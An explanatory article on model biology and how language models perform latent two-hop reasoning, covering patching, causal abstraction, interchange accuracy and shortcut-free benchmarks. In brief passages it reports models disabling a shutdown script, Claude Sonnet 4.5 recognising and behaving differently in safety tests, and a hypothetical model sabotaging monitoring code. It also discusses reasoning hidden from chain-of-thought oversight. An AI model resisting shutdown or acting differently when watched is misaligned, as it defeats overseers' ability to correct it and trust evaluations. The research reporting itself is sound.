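# Model biology and two-hop reasoning: how language models represent intermediate steps

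## What model biology asks, and why it uses two-hop questions

Model biology is the study of trained AI models using the methods of an empirical science. Researchers observe a model's internals or behavior, then change something and see what happens. Engineers write the algorithm that trains a large language model, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Because they don't write the procedure the finished model follows to answer a question, anyone who wants to know that procedure has to investigate the model much as one would investigate an organism, which is why the field is named after biology.

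A common test case is the two-hop question, which takes two facts to answer. For example, completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that Ono was his wife. Lennon's name appears in neither the question nor the answer. A language model that answers correctly may have identified Lennon first, or it may have linked the song directly to Ono, since her name appears near its title in plenty of text. Telling these two possibilities apart requires some knowledge of how the model works internally.

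### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and produces new text one token at a time. At each token position it holds a hidden state, a vector (a long list of numbers) that it updates in a series of layers. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examined open models with between 32 and 80 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, a simple kind of neural network), which works on each position separately.

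Both parts add their results to the hidden state, so the vector accumulates information as it passes through the layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this running total, called the residual stream, as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, it encodes little more than the token at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the model's prediction of the next token. One run from input tokens to prediction is called a forward pass.

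Within a forward pass, information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. The hidden state at "Imagine" can therefore include information from the preceding words, "the spouse of the performer of", but the model predicts the answer from the hidden state at the final "is". If the model uses Lennon as an intermediate step, whatever it computes about him must reach that last position with enough layers left to use it.

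A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. Each token it produces joins the input for the next forward pass, so a model that first writes "John Lennon performed Imagine" can then retrieve his wife's name with all its layers available again. These written steps are called a chain of thought. Latent reasoning takes place in the hidden states and produces no text. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies models through their internals, compared the chain of thought to a notepad in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He doesn't need a notepad for six times five, but he would rather have paper for 7,853 times 8,427.5698. In studies of latent two-hop reasoning, the model must answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps.

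### The two hops

Researchers write a fact as a triple of an entity, a relation and another entity. The example joins (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) to (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). The song is the head entity, which the question names. Lennon is the bridge entity, because he ends the first fact and begins the second, and Ono is the answer entity. The example comes from Biran and colleagues, who call these the source, bridge and target. The first hop goes from the song to Lennon, and the second goes from Lennon to Ono.

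Such pairs are easy to find. Biran and colleagues assembled 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, drew 45,595 from the same database, covering 52 types of combination. One of their examples asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. The bridge can also be a number. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, where the bridge is 86 and the answer is radon.

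Biran and colleagues start from the natural hypothesis that a model runs the same fact-retrieval routine twice, first on the song to get Lennon and then on Lennon to get Ono. They also mention that a model could instead treat "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation and go straight from the song to Ono, without using Lennon as an intermediate step.

### Two uses of the word "biology"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare training a language model to evolution, since both are simple processes that produce intricate results. Biology advanced when the microscope made cells visible, and they hope their own tools will similarly reveal the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the AI company where they did the work. Their equivalent of cells is features, learned units that are active when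 a particular concept is present. They then draw attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another as the model produced a particular output.

They add that the analogy has limits, since cells have clear boundaries and nobody has yet defined exactly what a feature is. The microscope is also weak so far. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe come from that quarter. They offer these cases as existence proofs, which are evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts but don't show everything the model does.

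Nanda uses "model biology" more broadly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he placed it midway between ambitious efforts to reverse-engineer a network down to its neurons and modest efforts to apply simple tools to immediate jobs, such as catching misuse. For him, it is the study of a model's higher-level properties, including whether it is deceptive, whether it has goals, why it did something strange, and ultimately whether anyone should be concerned. Google DeepMind's interpretability team defined it similarly in a late 2025 post, as the study of "qualitative properties and factors driving model behavior".

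That definition doesn't require looking at hidden states, and Nanda's own example didn't involve doing so. Palisade Research had published a demonstration in which models working through maths problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut them down. Nanda's colleague Sen Rajamanoharan read the models' chains of thought and came to suspect that the models were confused and took the shutdown as an obstacle to the task in their instructions. When he changed the instructions to state that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance fell to zero.

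Two-hop experiments belong to the kind of model biology that Lindsey and colleagues do, which uses tools to examine a model's internal features, but they follow the same logic as Rajamanoharan's work. He guessed that a line in the prompt produced a behaviour, changed only that line, and saw the behaviour change. A two-hop experimenter changes a hidden state instead, and the problem is small enough that the guess can be exact.

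Some researchers would prefer to model the field on physics. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025), a LessWrong post, argues that dissecting a model into features produces millions of them, which can combine in an astronomical number of ways, whereas thermodynamics describes a gas of countless molecules with a few variables such as pressure and temperature. The post expresses hope for similarly general laws about language models, and cites evidence that different networks converge on similar internal patterns. One commenter objected that people steer models through local interventions, and that if a one-sentence rhyme can get past a model's safeguards, a theory that averages over millions of parameters will miss the event that matters. The objection also applies to the Lennon example. A general law might make an intermediate step likely, but it would average away the details needed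 to tell whether this model took that step on this prompt.

### What to ask about an intermediate step

For the Lennon example, the questions are these:

- Does the model represent Lennon at all while it processes the prompt?
- Where? A location has two coordinates, a layer and a token position: an early layer at "Imagine", say, or a late one at "is".
- In what form? The vector might be one that the output matrix would turn straight into the word "Lennon", or it might carry the same information in some other code.
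- Does the answer depend on it?
- Does the same representation serve other questions, such as where Lennon was born?

The form in which a model represents the intermediate answer may determine whether the second hop works. Balesni, Korbak and Evans speculate in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) that a representation suited to making the model write a name may be unsuited to looking up further facts about the person named.

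Dependence is the hardest to establish, because models do many things at once. Nanda illustrates this with the question of which sport Michael Jordan plays. A model probably retrieves the fact, but the word "Jordan" alone also makes "basketball" more likely, and basketball is a common sport anyway. Similarly, a hidden state could represent Lennon even if the model reached "Yoko Ono" through some association with the song.

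Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a test of whether a model uses one representation to answer several questions. Researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude four prompts about France, on its capital, language, continent and currency. In each prompt, they replaced the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If Claude had a separate representation of the country for each kind of question, the edit should have changed at most one answer.

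### Why two-hop questions suit the purpose

With a two-hop question, the researcher knows in advance what the intermediate step should be, which is not always possible. When Nanda reverse-engineered a small network that did modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), he had no idea beforehand that it would use Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. In the Lennon example, the researcher can look for a specific name. Because that name is in neither the prompt nor the correct answer, a hidden state that encodes it is doing more than repeating the input or preparing the output.

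Replacing the bridge also leads to a specific prediction. If a researcher replaces the representation of Lennon with one of Barack Obama, leaves the prompt alone, and the second hop uses that representation, the model should answer "Michelle Obama". Almost any damage to a network produces wrong answers, but random damage is very unlikely to produce this one, so it is much stronger evidence than a wrong answer alone. Lindsey and colleagues got this type of result by replacing Texas with California in a question about Dallas. Anthropic did so with a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6.

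Each hop can also be tested on its own. If a model correctly completes both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" but fails on the combined question, missing knowledge can't explain the failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues (2023) with formalising this shortfall as the compositionality gap.

The drawback of two-hop questions is their narrow setting. Google DeepMind's team complains that most work on model internals implicitly looks at single forward passes, while most of the interesting behaviour of leading models involves long chains of thought. That criticism clearly applies to two-hop research.

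### Practical stakes

How a model answers two-hop questions matters partly because it affects what happens when a developer edits a fact. Suppose a developer changes the model's record of who Lennon's spouse is. If the model answers the two-hop question by going through Lennon, the new fact should carry over to "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" without another edit. If it has stored a direct link from the song to Ono, it will still give the old answer. The edit will also leave unchanged any other consequence that the model learned separately.

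Researchers can easily misjudge how far an edit to a model reaches. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda described a well-known experiment in which David Bau's research group edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to related questions, and the model gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But later work found that after a passing mention of the Eiffel Tower, the model would also say that Barack Obama was born in Rome. In Nanda's view, the edit left the old record in place and added a much stronger one that overrode it. He thinks attempts to delete dangerous knowledge from models often only suppress it too.

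Two-hop reasoning also matters for oversight. Developers can read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, but this helps only as long as the model needs to write its reasoning down. Two-hop questions require about the smallest amount of reasoning one could test. In a post that shares their paper's title, Balesni and his co-authors present them as a case study of whether models must put their reasoning into human language or can do equally well with opaque internal computation.

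Models have become better at answering two-hop questions without written reasoning. Greenblatt made the models answer immediately and found that GPT-4 got 9.7% of his two-hop questions right, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini reached 60% with filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question, which add no information but give the model more positions to compute in. Without them it scored 46%. Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning also can't be turned off, so Greenblatt counted every response that returned any reasoning as wrong. He concedes a small chance that some reasoning went unseen and inflated the result. On four-hop questions, every model he tried scored at or near chance.

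Ward, Gould and colleagues measured the same ability on a much wider range of problems in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without a chain of thought, correctly answers half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes, and that this time has doubled about every year since 2019 across frontier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* extends the measurement to a newer OpenAI model, with very wide margins of error.

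If models do more of their reasoning outside the text, overseers will have to look for it in the hidden states. Google DeepMind's team thinks a shift to models that reason in vectors is likely, and gives high priority to finding a substitute for the readable chain of thought, for instance by translating the vectors into ordinary language. That translation can work only if the vectors contain the intermediate facts in some readable form, and two-hop questions are an easy way to check whether they do.

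## What counts as a mechanistic answer

Finding Stevie Wonder's name in a hidden state doesn't by itself explain how a model completes "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who study model internals are looking for explanations of this kind. Such explanations are useful partly because knowing which parts cause an outcome gives some idea of how to change it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would count against it.

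A full explanation of the "Superstition" prompt would identify where the network represents Wonder, which components produce that representation, and which components use it to retrieve his mother's name, Lula Hardaway. A single experiment usually establishes only part of this.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. The researcher then runs the model on a base prompt, replaces the hidden state at the corresponding place with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. The patch can range from a whole layer to the value of a single neuron.

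Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on an unrelated prompt. If the model still gives the right answer, either it didn't need the component or another component can do the same job.

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state. This vector is often the difference between the average hidden state for prompts about one thing and the average for prompts about another. For example, adding the Michael Jackson average minus the Stevie Wonder average should push the model's computation from Wonder towards Jackson.

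### Grades of evidence

The weakest evidence that a model reasons through a bridge entity is that researchers can decode the entity from a hidden state. They often do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from the model's activity. If the probe predicts Wonder, the state carries information about him, but the answer may come from a direct link between the song and Hardaway.

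Evidence is better if changing the hidden state changes the answer. Suppose a researcher ablates the state and the model no longer says "Lula Hardaway". The answer then depends on something in that state, but not necessarily on a representation of Stevie Wonder. The state might also encode that the question asks for a person, and losing that information would change the answer too.

The evidence is much stronger when patching produces a particular new answer. For example, a researcher might patch in a state that represents Michael Jackson, and the model then names his mother, Katherine Jackson. This shows that later layers can use the patched state to find his mother. It doesn't show how the model builds such a state, or whether it finds the answer the same way on other prompts.

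To answer that, researchers have to identify the components that write the bridge and those that read it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that decoding describes each activation vector in isolation, while many behaviours come from components working together across layers. Researchers call a connected set of such components a circuit. In the "Superstition" case, a circuit might consist of an MLP that writes Wonder's identity at the song title, an attention head that copies it to the last token, and a later MLP that turns it into Hardaway's name. A circuit that reproduces the answer perfectly may not be the only one that does, and it may apply only to the prompts researchers used to find it.

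The most demanding test of a mechanistic account is whether it predicts new cases, including failures. For example, if a model reasons through the singer and wrongly identifies the singer of "Superstition" as Marvin Gaye, it should name Gaye's mother when asked for the singer's mother. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts a definition of representation that allows for such errors. An internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong about the property.

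They also cite Huang and colleagues, who located causal variables inside models and used them to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. No finite set of new cases rules out every rival explanation.

Researchers can gather some of this evidence without looking inside the model. Williams and colleagues think the field underuses behavioural evidence, and recommend studying edge cases and patterns of failure for signs of particular algorithms. For example, if a model consistently names the mother of the wrong singer, that error is a strong hint about its method.

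### The two hops as a causal model

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing some variables from others. The two-hop algorithm is:

b = r₁(e)

a = r₂(b)

Here e is the head entity, b is the bridge and a is the answer. In the example, r₁ maps a song to its singer ("Superstition" to Stevie Wonder), and r₂ maps a person to their mother (Stevie Wonder to Lula Hardaway). The hypothesis is that some hidden state h in the network plays the role of b.

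The algorithm must match the network under interventions as well as in ordinary runs. Geiger and colleagues express the requirement as:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's values. A researcher can apply i to the network, run it and translate the result with τ, or translate i with ω first and then run the algorithm under the translated intervention. If the algorithm is a correct abstraction of the network, both methods give the same values.

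The usual intervention is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input. In a network, this is a form of activation patching. If the base song e is "Superstition" and the source song e′ is "Thriller", the intervention on the algorithm replaces b with r₁(e′), Michael Jackson, so the answer becomes r₂(r₁(e′)), Katherine Jackson. In the network, the researcher overwrites h(e) with h(e′) and checks whether the model also outputs Katherine Jackson.

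If the source prompt also asks for the singer's mother, a late hidden state may already contain "Katherine Jackson", and patching it would just copy the answer. An early state at the song title may contain only the title "Thriller", so the model would still have to identify the singer after the patch.

A source prompt such as "The birthplace of the producer of 'Thriller' is" separates these possibilities. Quincy Jones produced "Thriller" and was born in Chicago. If the patch carries the source's answer, the model should output "Chicago". If it carries only the title, the model should output the name of Jackson's mother, because the base prompt still refers to the singer. If it carries the bridge, the model should output the name of Jones's mother, Sarah.

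The algorithm also predicts that some patches should leave the answer unchanged. Patching in the singer from "Sir Duke", another Stevie Wonder song, should still give Lula Hardaway. Causal scrubbing, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) includes in its survey of related work, relies on replacements like this that should preserve behaviour.

Over many pairs of songs, the success rate is called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

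IIA = (pairs where the patched network answers r₂(r₁(e′))) ÷ (all pairs tested)

Suppose a researcher tests 200 pairs of songs by different singers, after checking that the model answers both questions in each pair correctly without a patch. With the patch, the model gives the source singer's mother in 150 cases, still gives the base singer's mother in 30, and gives another answer in 20. The IIA is 150/200, or 75%.

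The answer changed in 170 cases, so a researcher who counted every change as a success would report 85%. But 20 of those answers were odd, and they look more like damage. In the 30 cases where the answer didn't change, the model might have used a direct link from the song to the mother, or kept a second copy of the singer somewhere else.

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an IIA of 100% means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network on the cases tested, and anything lower means it does so approximately. Researchers still have to decide whether 75% is good enough.

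Swapping a whole hidden state also transfers everything else in it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to swap only the part that encodes one variable. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the patched state in this form:

ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)Wh + DWh′]

The matrix W changes the coordinates of the hidden state, D selects the coordinates that should hold the bridge, and I is the identity matrix. The method takes the selected coordinates from the source state h′, keeps the others from the base state h, and converts the result back to the original coordinates. Training adjusts W, but not the network, to maximize how often the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts.

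This change of coordinates is sometimes necessary. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and determines whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. No set of individual neurons corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but a simple rotation of the hidden layer revealed them.

### Probes that find too much

A powerful probe can learn the answer by itself. If the network's hidden states identify the song title, a probe trained on enough songs could learn who sang each one. It would then output "Stevie Wonder" even if the network had never computed the singer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a long debate over how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers proposed controls for memorisation and measures of complexity, but never agreed on a solution.

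A common precaution is to use a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, because information this easy to extract is probably easy for later layers to extract too. But whether those layers use it is still a guess. Patching tests this directly, which is the main reason the stronger grades of evidence all involve interventions or predictions.

### Interventions that create unnatural states

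Patching and steering can put the network into states it never reaches on its own. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example. Suppose the hidden states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. If a patch combines the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point, the result is about 1.41r from the centre, well outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found similar departures from natural activity with three common methods, including DAS. They also note that some experiments by Lindsey and colleagues multiply feature values by as much as 15.

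An unnatural state can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues build a network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if their total activity is above zero. The first two units detect ordinary A inputs, and the third stays silent on every natural input. They then take two B inputs and add the average difference between A and B, as in steering. The network now classifies both as A, but for one of them the change comes entirely from the third unit, which reaches 0.5 while the other two stay at zero. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the intervention had worked through the network's usual mechanism.

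The side effects may also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of this network, the same intervention produces class A in some contexts and class C in others where the network would not normally choose C.

If a patched hidden state differs from those the model normally produces, the difference can't affect the output unless later layers are sensitive to it. Researchers can also use only whole hidden states from real prompts, so that each patched vector is one the model produces. That helps, but the combination may still be unnatural, as when the patched state represents Michael Jackson while the surrounding tokens still mention "Superstition".

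Another option is to train the intervention to stay close to natural states. Grant and colleagues modified DAS to penalize divergence from these states. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, alignments with less divergence also transferred better to new classes. But they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence, and hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is reduced.

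### Many explanations for one behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute even this simple function in several ways, by combining AND, OR and NOT differently.

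Inside the network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly without the rest of it. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations, for a total of 45,543. A search in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms to neurons that implemented them, found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with each other.

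Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that several explanations can be acceptable because different descriptions suit different purposes, much as biologists can study an animal's cells or its organs. This view is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found between explanations with the same purpose and level of description.

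Méloux and colleagues discuss other options. Researchers could require an explanation to account for what the excluded components do, or to pass several different kinds of test. They could also accept any explanation that predicts and controls behaviour. In the paper's experiments, choosing the simplest circuit doesn't narrow the candidates to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

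How much this affects two-hop research is unclear. XOR has only four possible inputs, so researchers have few ways to separate rival explanations. With two-hop questions, they can vary thousands of songs, singers and relations, which should eliminate many more explanations. The two-hop claim is also less detailed than a full circuit. Dozens of circuits could use a representation of Stevie Wonder, so a researcher could be confident about the representation without knowing which circuit is right. But language models are far larger than these networks, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why.

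### Mappings that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for the bridge entity through a linear change of coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping is unrestricted, then under a few mild assumptions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that solves the task.

The proof depends on two facts about typical networks: different inputs lead to different hidden states, and for every output, some hidden state produces it. Because of the first fact, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the exact input from the hidden state. It can then compute the algorithm's answer for that input and, because of the second fact, choose a hidden state that makes the network output it. In effect, the mapping performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

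Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". With a powerful non-linear mapping, they reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions gives more believable results. As one of the language models learned the task, the linear IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings. They also admit that even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the mapping had learned part of the task. Linear mappings would also miss any information the model encodes non-linearly.

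A better safeguard is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear mapping failed. In the two-hop example, a researcher could fit the mapping on some singers, then test it on other singers and on questions about birthplaces instead of mothers. Patching whole hidden states avoids the problem because it involves no learned mapping, but it identifies less precisely which part of the state matters.

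Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but distinguish implementation from explanation. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some mapping makes the two match, however contrived the mapping, because it lets the researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But an implementation explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do in untested situations. That seems right for two-hop questions, because a mapping that locates Stevie Wonder only for the songs used to fit it explains very little about how the model answers questions about songs.

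### How complete an explanation must be

Even a well-tested account of the "Superstition" prompt leaves most of the model unexplained, and researchers disagree about whether that matters. The ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer nearly the whole network, and a central difficulty is deciding what its parts are. Williams and colleagues report that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints", and they object that this assumes there is one correct way to divide a network. For example, when researchers extract features from a model, the settings they choose affect whether they get a few broad features or many narrow ones, and they have no principled way to choose between the two.

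Nanda has largely given up on the ambitious goal of reverse engineering models. He announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that his team had moved to problems that bear directly on AI safety. The team would measure its progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which stand in for something they will need later.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders, a tool for extracting features, was part of the reason. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls spending the first half of 2024 trying to improve measures of how well these tools reconstructed a model's activity, and learning little from it. The team learned much more by testing the tools on actual tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew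 which concept they were looking for, as they do in a two-hop experiment.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh replies that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric, and warns that tools for putting a model's internal states into words can make up the reasoning they report. Nanda's standard is meant to catch such mistakes, since a tool that makes things up should do badly on a task with a known answer. But the standard depends on finding a task that resembles the real problem closely enough.

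The pragmatic standard doesn't remove the need for causal explanations. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. Before deciding how to respond, its developers would need strong evidence about whether the model did this deliberately or because it was confused.

It also doesn't avoid the worry about unnatural states. Nanda's favourite case is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared perfectly behaved in safety tests because it recognised that they were tests. Anthropic measured how the model's activity differed between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference during the evaluations. This seemed to stop the model from recognising the tests, so the evaluations became informative again. Nanda is right that nobody needed to reverse-engineer the model to do this.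 But the results are a good guide to how Claude behaves with real users only if the altered states are close enough to the states those users would produce.

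## Testing whether a model combines two facts or uses a shortcut

Researchers can learn a fair amount about two-hop reasoning from a model's answers, without looking at its hidden states. For closed commercial models, outsiders usually have no other option. But a model can answer a two-hop question correctly by using a shortcut or guessing, so its raw score can overstate how often it combines the two facts.

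### How a model can skip the bridge

In the prompt "The country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born is", the bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same example. It is a follow-up to the paper with the prompt about the singer of "Superstition".

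Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could answer correctly by recalling that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted that year's games. But Johansson is American, and a model that has often seen her name near "United States" may have memorised the link between them.

The model could also guess from the relation alone. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so a model that ignored Johansson would still have a decent chance of answering correctly. Or the model could default to "United States" because it is a common way to complete almost any sentence that asks for a country.

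Yang and colleagues call the memorised link a subject-object shortcut and group the two kinds of guess as relation-object shortcuts. With either shortcut, the model needs only part of the question. Names can also reveal the bridge. A model can guess which country the University of Washington is in from its name alone, which makes a question about that country's national anthem closer to a one-hop question.

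### The compositionality gap

The oldest standard measure doesn't control for most of this. Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022, as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those where it knows both facts:

gap = 1 − (questions with both hops and the combined answer right) ÷ (questions with both hops right)

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three small open models on 20 two-hop chains. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, answered all 20 first-hop questions and all 20 second-hop questions correctly, but only 12 of the combined questions, a gap of 40% (1 − 12/20). With a second phrasing of the combined questions, it got 14 right, and the gap fell to 30%. Gemma-3-1B got 11 right with either phrasing, a gap of 45%.

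When the models were wrong, they typically answered with the bridge. For example, a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country would answer "Denmark". These errors suggest that the model completed the first hop but not the second.

Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and general knowledge. Larger models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but their ability to combine facts improved more slowly, so the gap between the two didn't shrink.

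In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the measurement with newer models and a wider range of tasks, such as going from a book to its author's birth year. Across four of these tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion). The gains shrank at larger sizes, and the 70-billion-parameter model did as well as the instruction-tuned version of the largest one. Writing out reasoning before answering helped some models much more than others. OpenAI's o4-mini, which does this, had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o. For DeepSeek's models, the same comparison was 31% against 41%.

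One weakness of the gap is that it counts every correct combined answer as a success at combining the two facts. One of the 20 chains above goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The tower is in Paris, so a model could easily give the right capital without using France.

Yang and colleagues checked Press and colleagues' celebrity questions for this problem by searching Dolma, a public collection of training text, for documents that mention both the head entity and the answer. They found at least one such document for 85% of the questions, including every question about the capital of a person's country. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, although a shared document doesn't prove that any model used a shortcut. The true gaps may well have been larger than the published ones.

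### A benchmark designed to exclude shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a replacement test set called SOCRATES. They began with pairs of Wikidata facts that are each fairly well known but that people rarely put together, such as someone's birth year and the winner of a Nobel Prize that year. These pairs gave them about 100,000 test cases.

Yang and colleagues then removed every case in which the head and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their known names. Most developers don't release their training data, so the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections instead. Roughly 32,000 cases remained. Most had a year as the bridge, and removing many of those left 7,232.

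Two other filters dealt with less direct clues. One removed questions whose head and answer were connected by another well-known fact. The Johansson question fails this filter because the United States is also her country of birth. For the other filter, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the head's name alone, and dropped the question if either succeeded. The question about Natalie Portman's birthplace passes because nothing in her name suggests Israel.

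Guessing varies from model to model, so Yang and colleagues tested for it during the evaluation. Whenever a model answered a combined question correctly, they checked its answers to two versions with information missing. For a question about a Nobel Prize in someone's birth year, one version said only "the person's" birth year and the other said only "the year". If the model answered either version correctly, they excluded the question.

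Their examples from one open model, Qwen 2 72B, show why this matters:

- The model correctly said that Linus Pauling won the chemistry prize in the year Ryan Cayabyab was born, 1954. Without the name or the birth year, it named other chemists. This counts as a success.
- It correctly said that Albert Einstein won the physics prize in the year Turid Balke was born, 1921. But it also said Einstein when the prompt gave no indication of the year, so the question was excluded.
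- It correctly said that Jack Nicklaus won the Masters golf tournament in the year Mario Cuenca Sandoval was born, and then added that the year was 1966. When asked directly, the model knew that Sandoval was born in 1975. Nicklaus happened to win in both years.

In the last example, the model could recall both facts and gave the right answer, but it wrote the wrong year. The check detected this case because the model also named Nicklaus when the prompt didn't mention Sandoval.

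To stop models from reasoning in writing, Yang and colleagues presented each question as a blank to fill in and told the models not to explain. Some models named the bridge anyway or listed several possible answers, and the researchers threw out those responses too.

The final measure is latent composability. It is the opposite of the compositionality gap, calculated on the questions that remain:

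latent composability = (remaining questions with both hops and the combined answer right) ÷ (remaining questions with both hops right)

This composability figure is probably too low in one respect, because it excludes every question the model would have guessed correctly anyway. A model that would have guessed Einstein might still have worked out 1921 and then retrieved Einstein. Shortcuts that the document search missed would make the figure too high. To test for these, Yang and colleagues took the questions with a country as the bridge and also excluded any whose head and answer appeared together in a Google search. Among the five models with enough questions left to measure, composability fell by only about 3% of its value on average.

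They evaluated 41 models. The two best did very well when the bridge was a country and very badly when it was a year:

| Model | Country as bridge | Year as bridge | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

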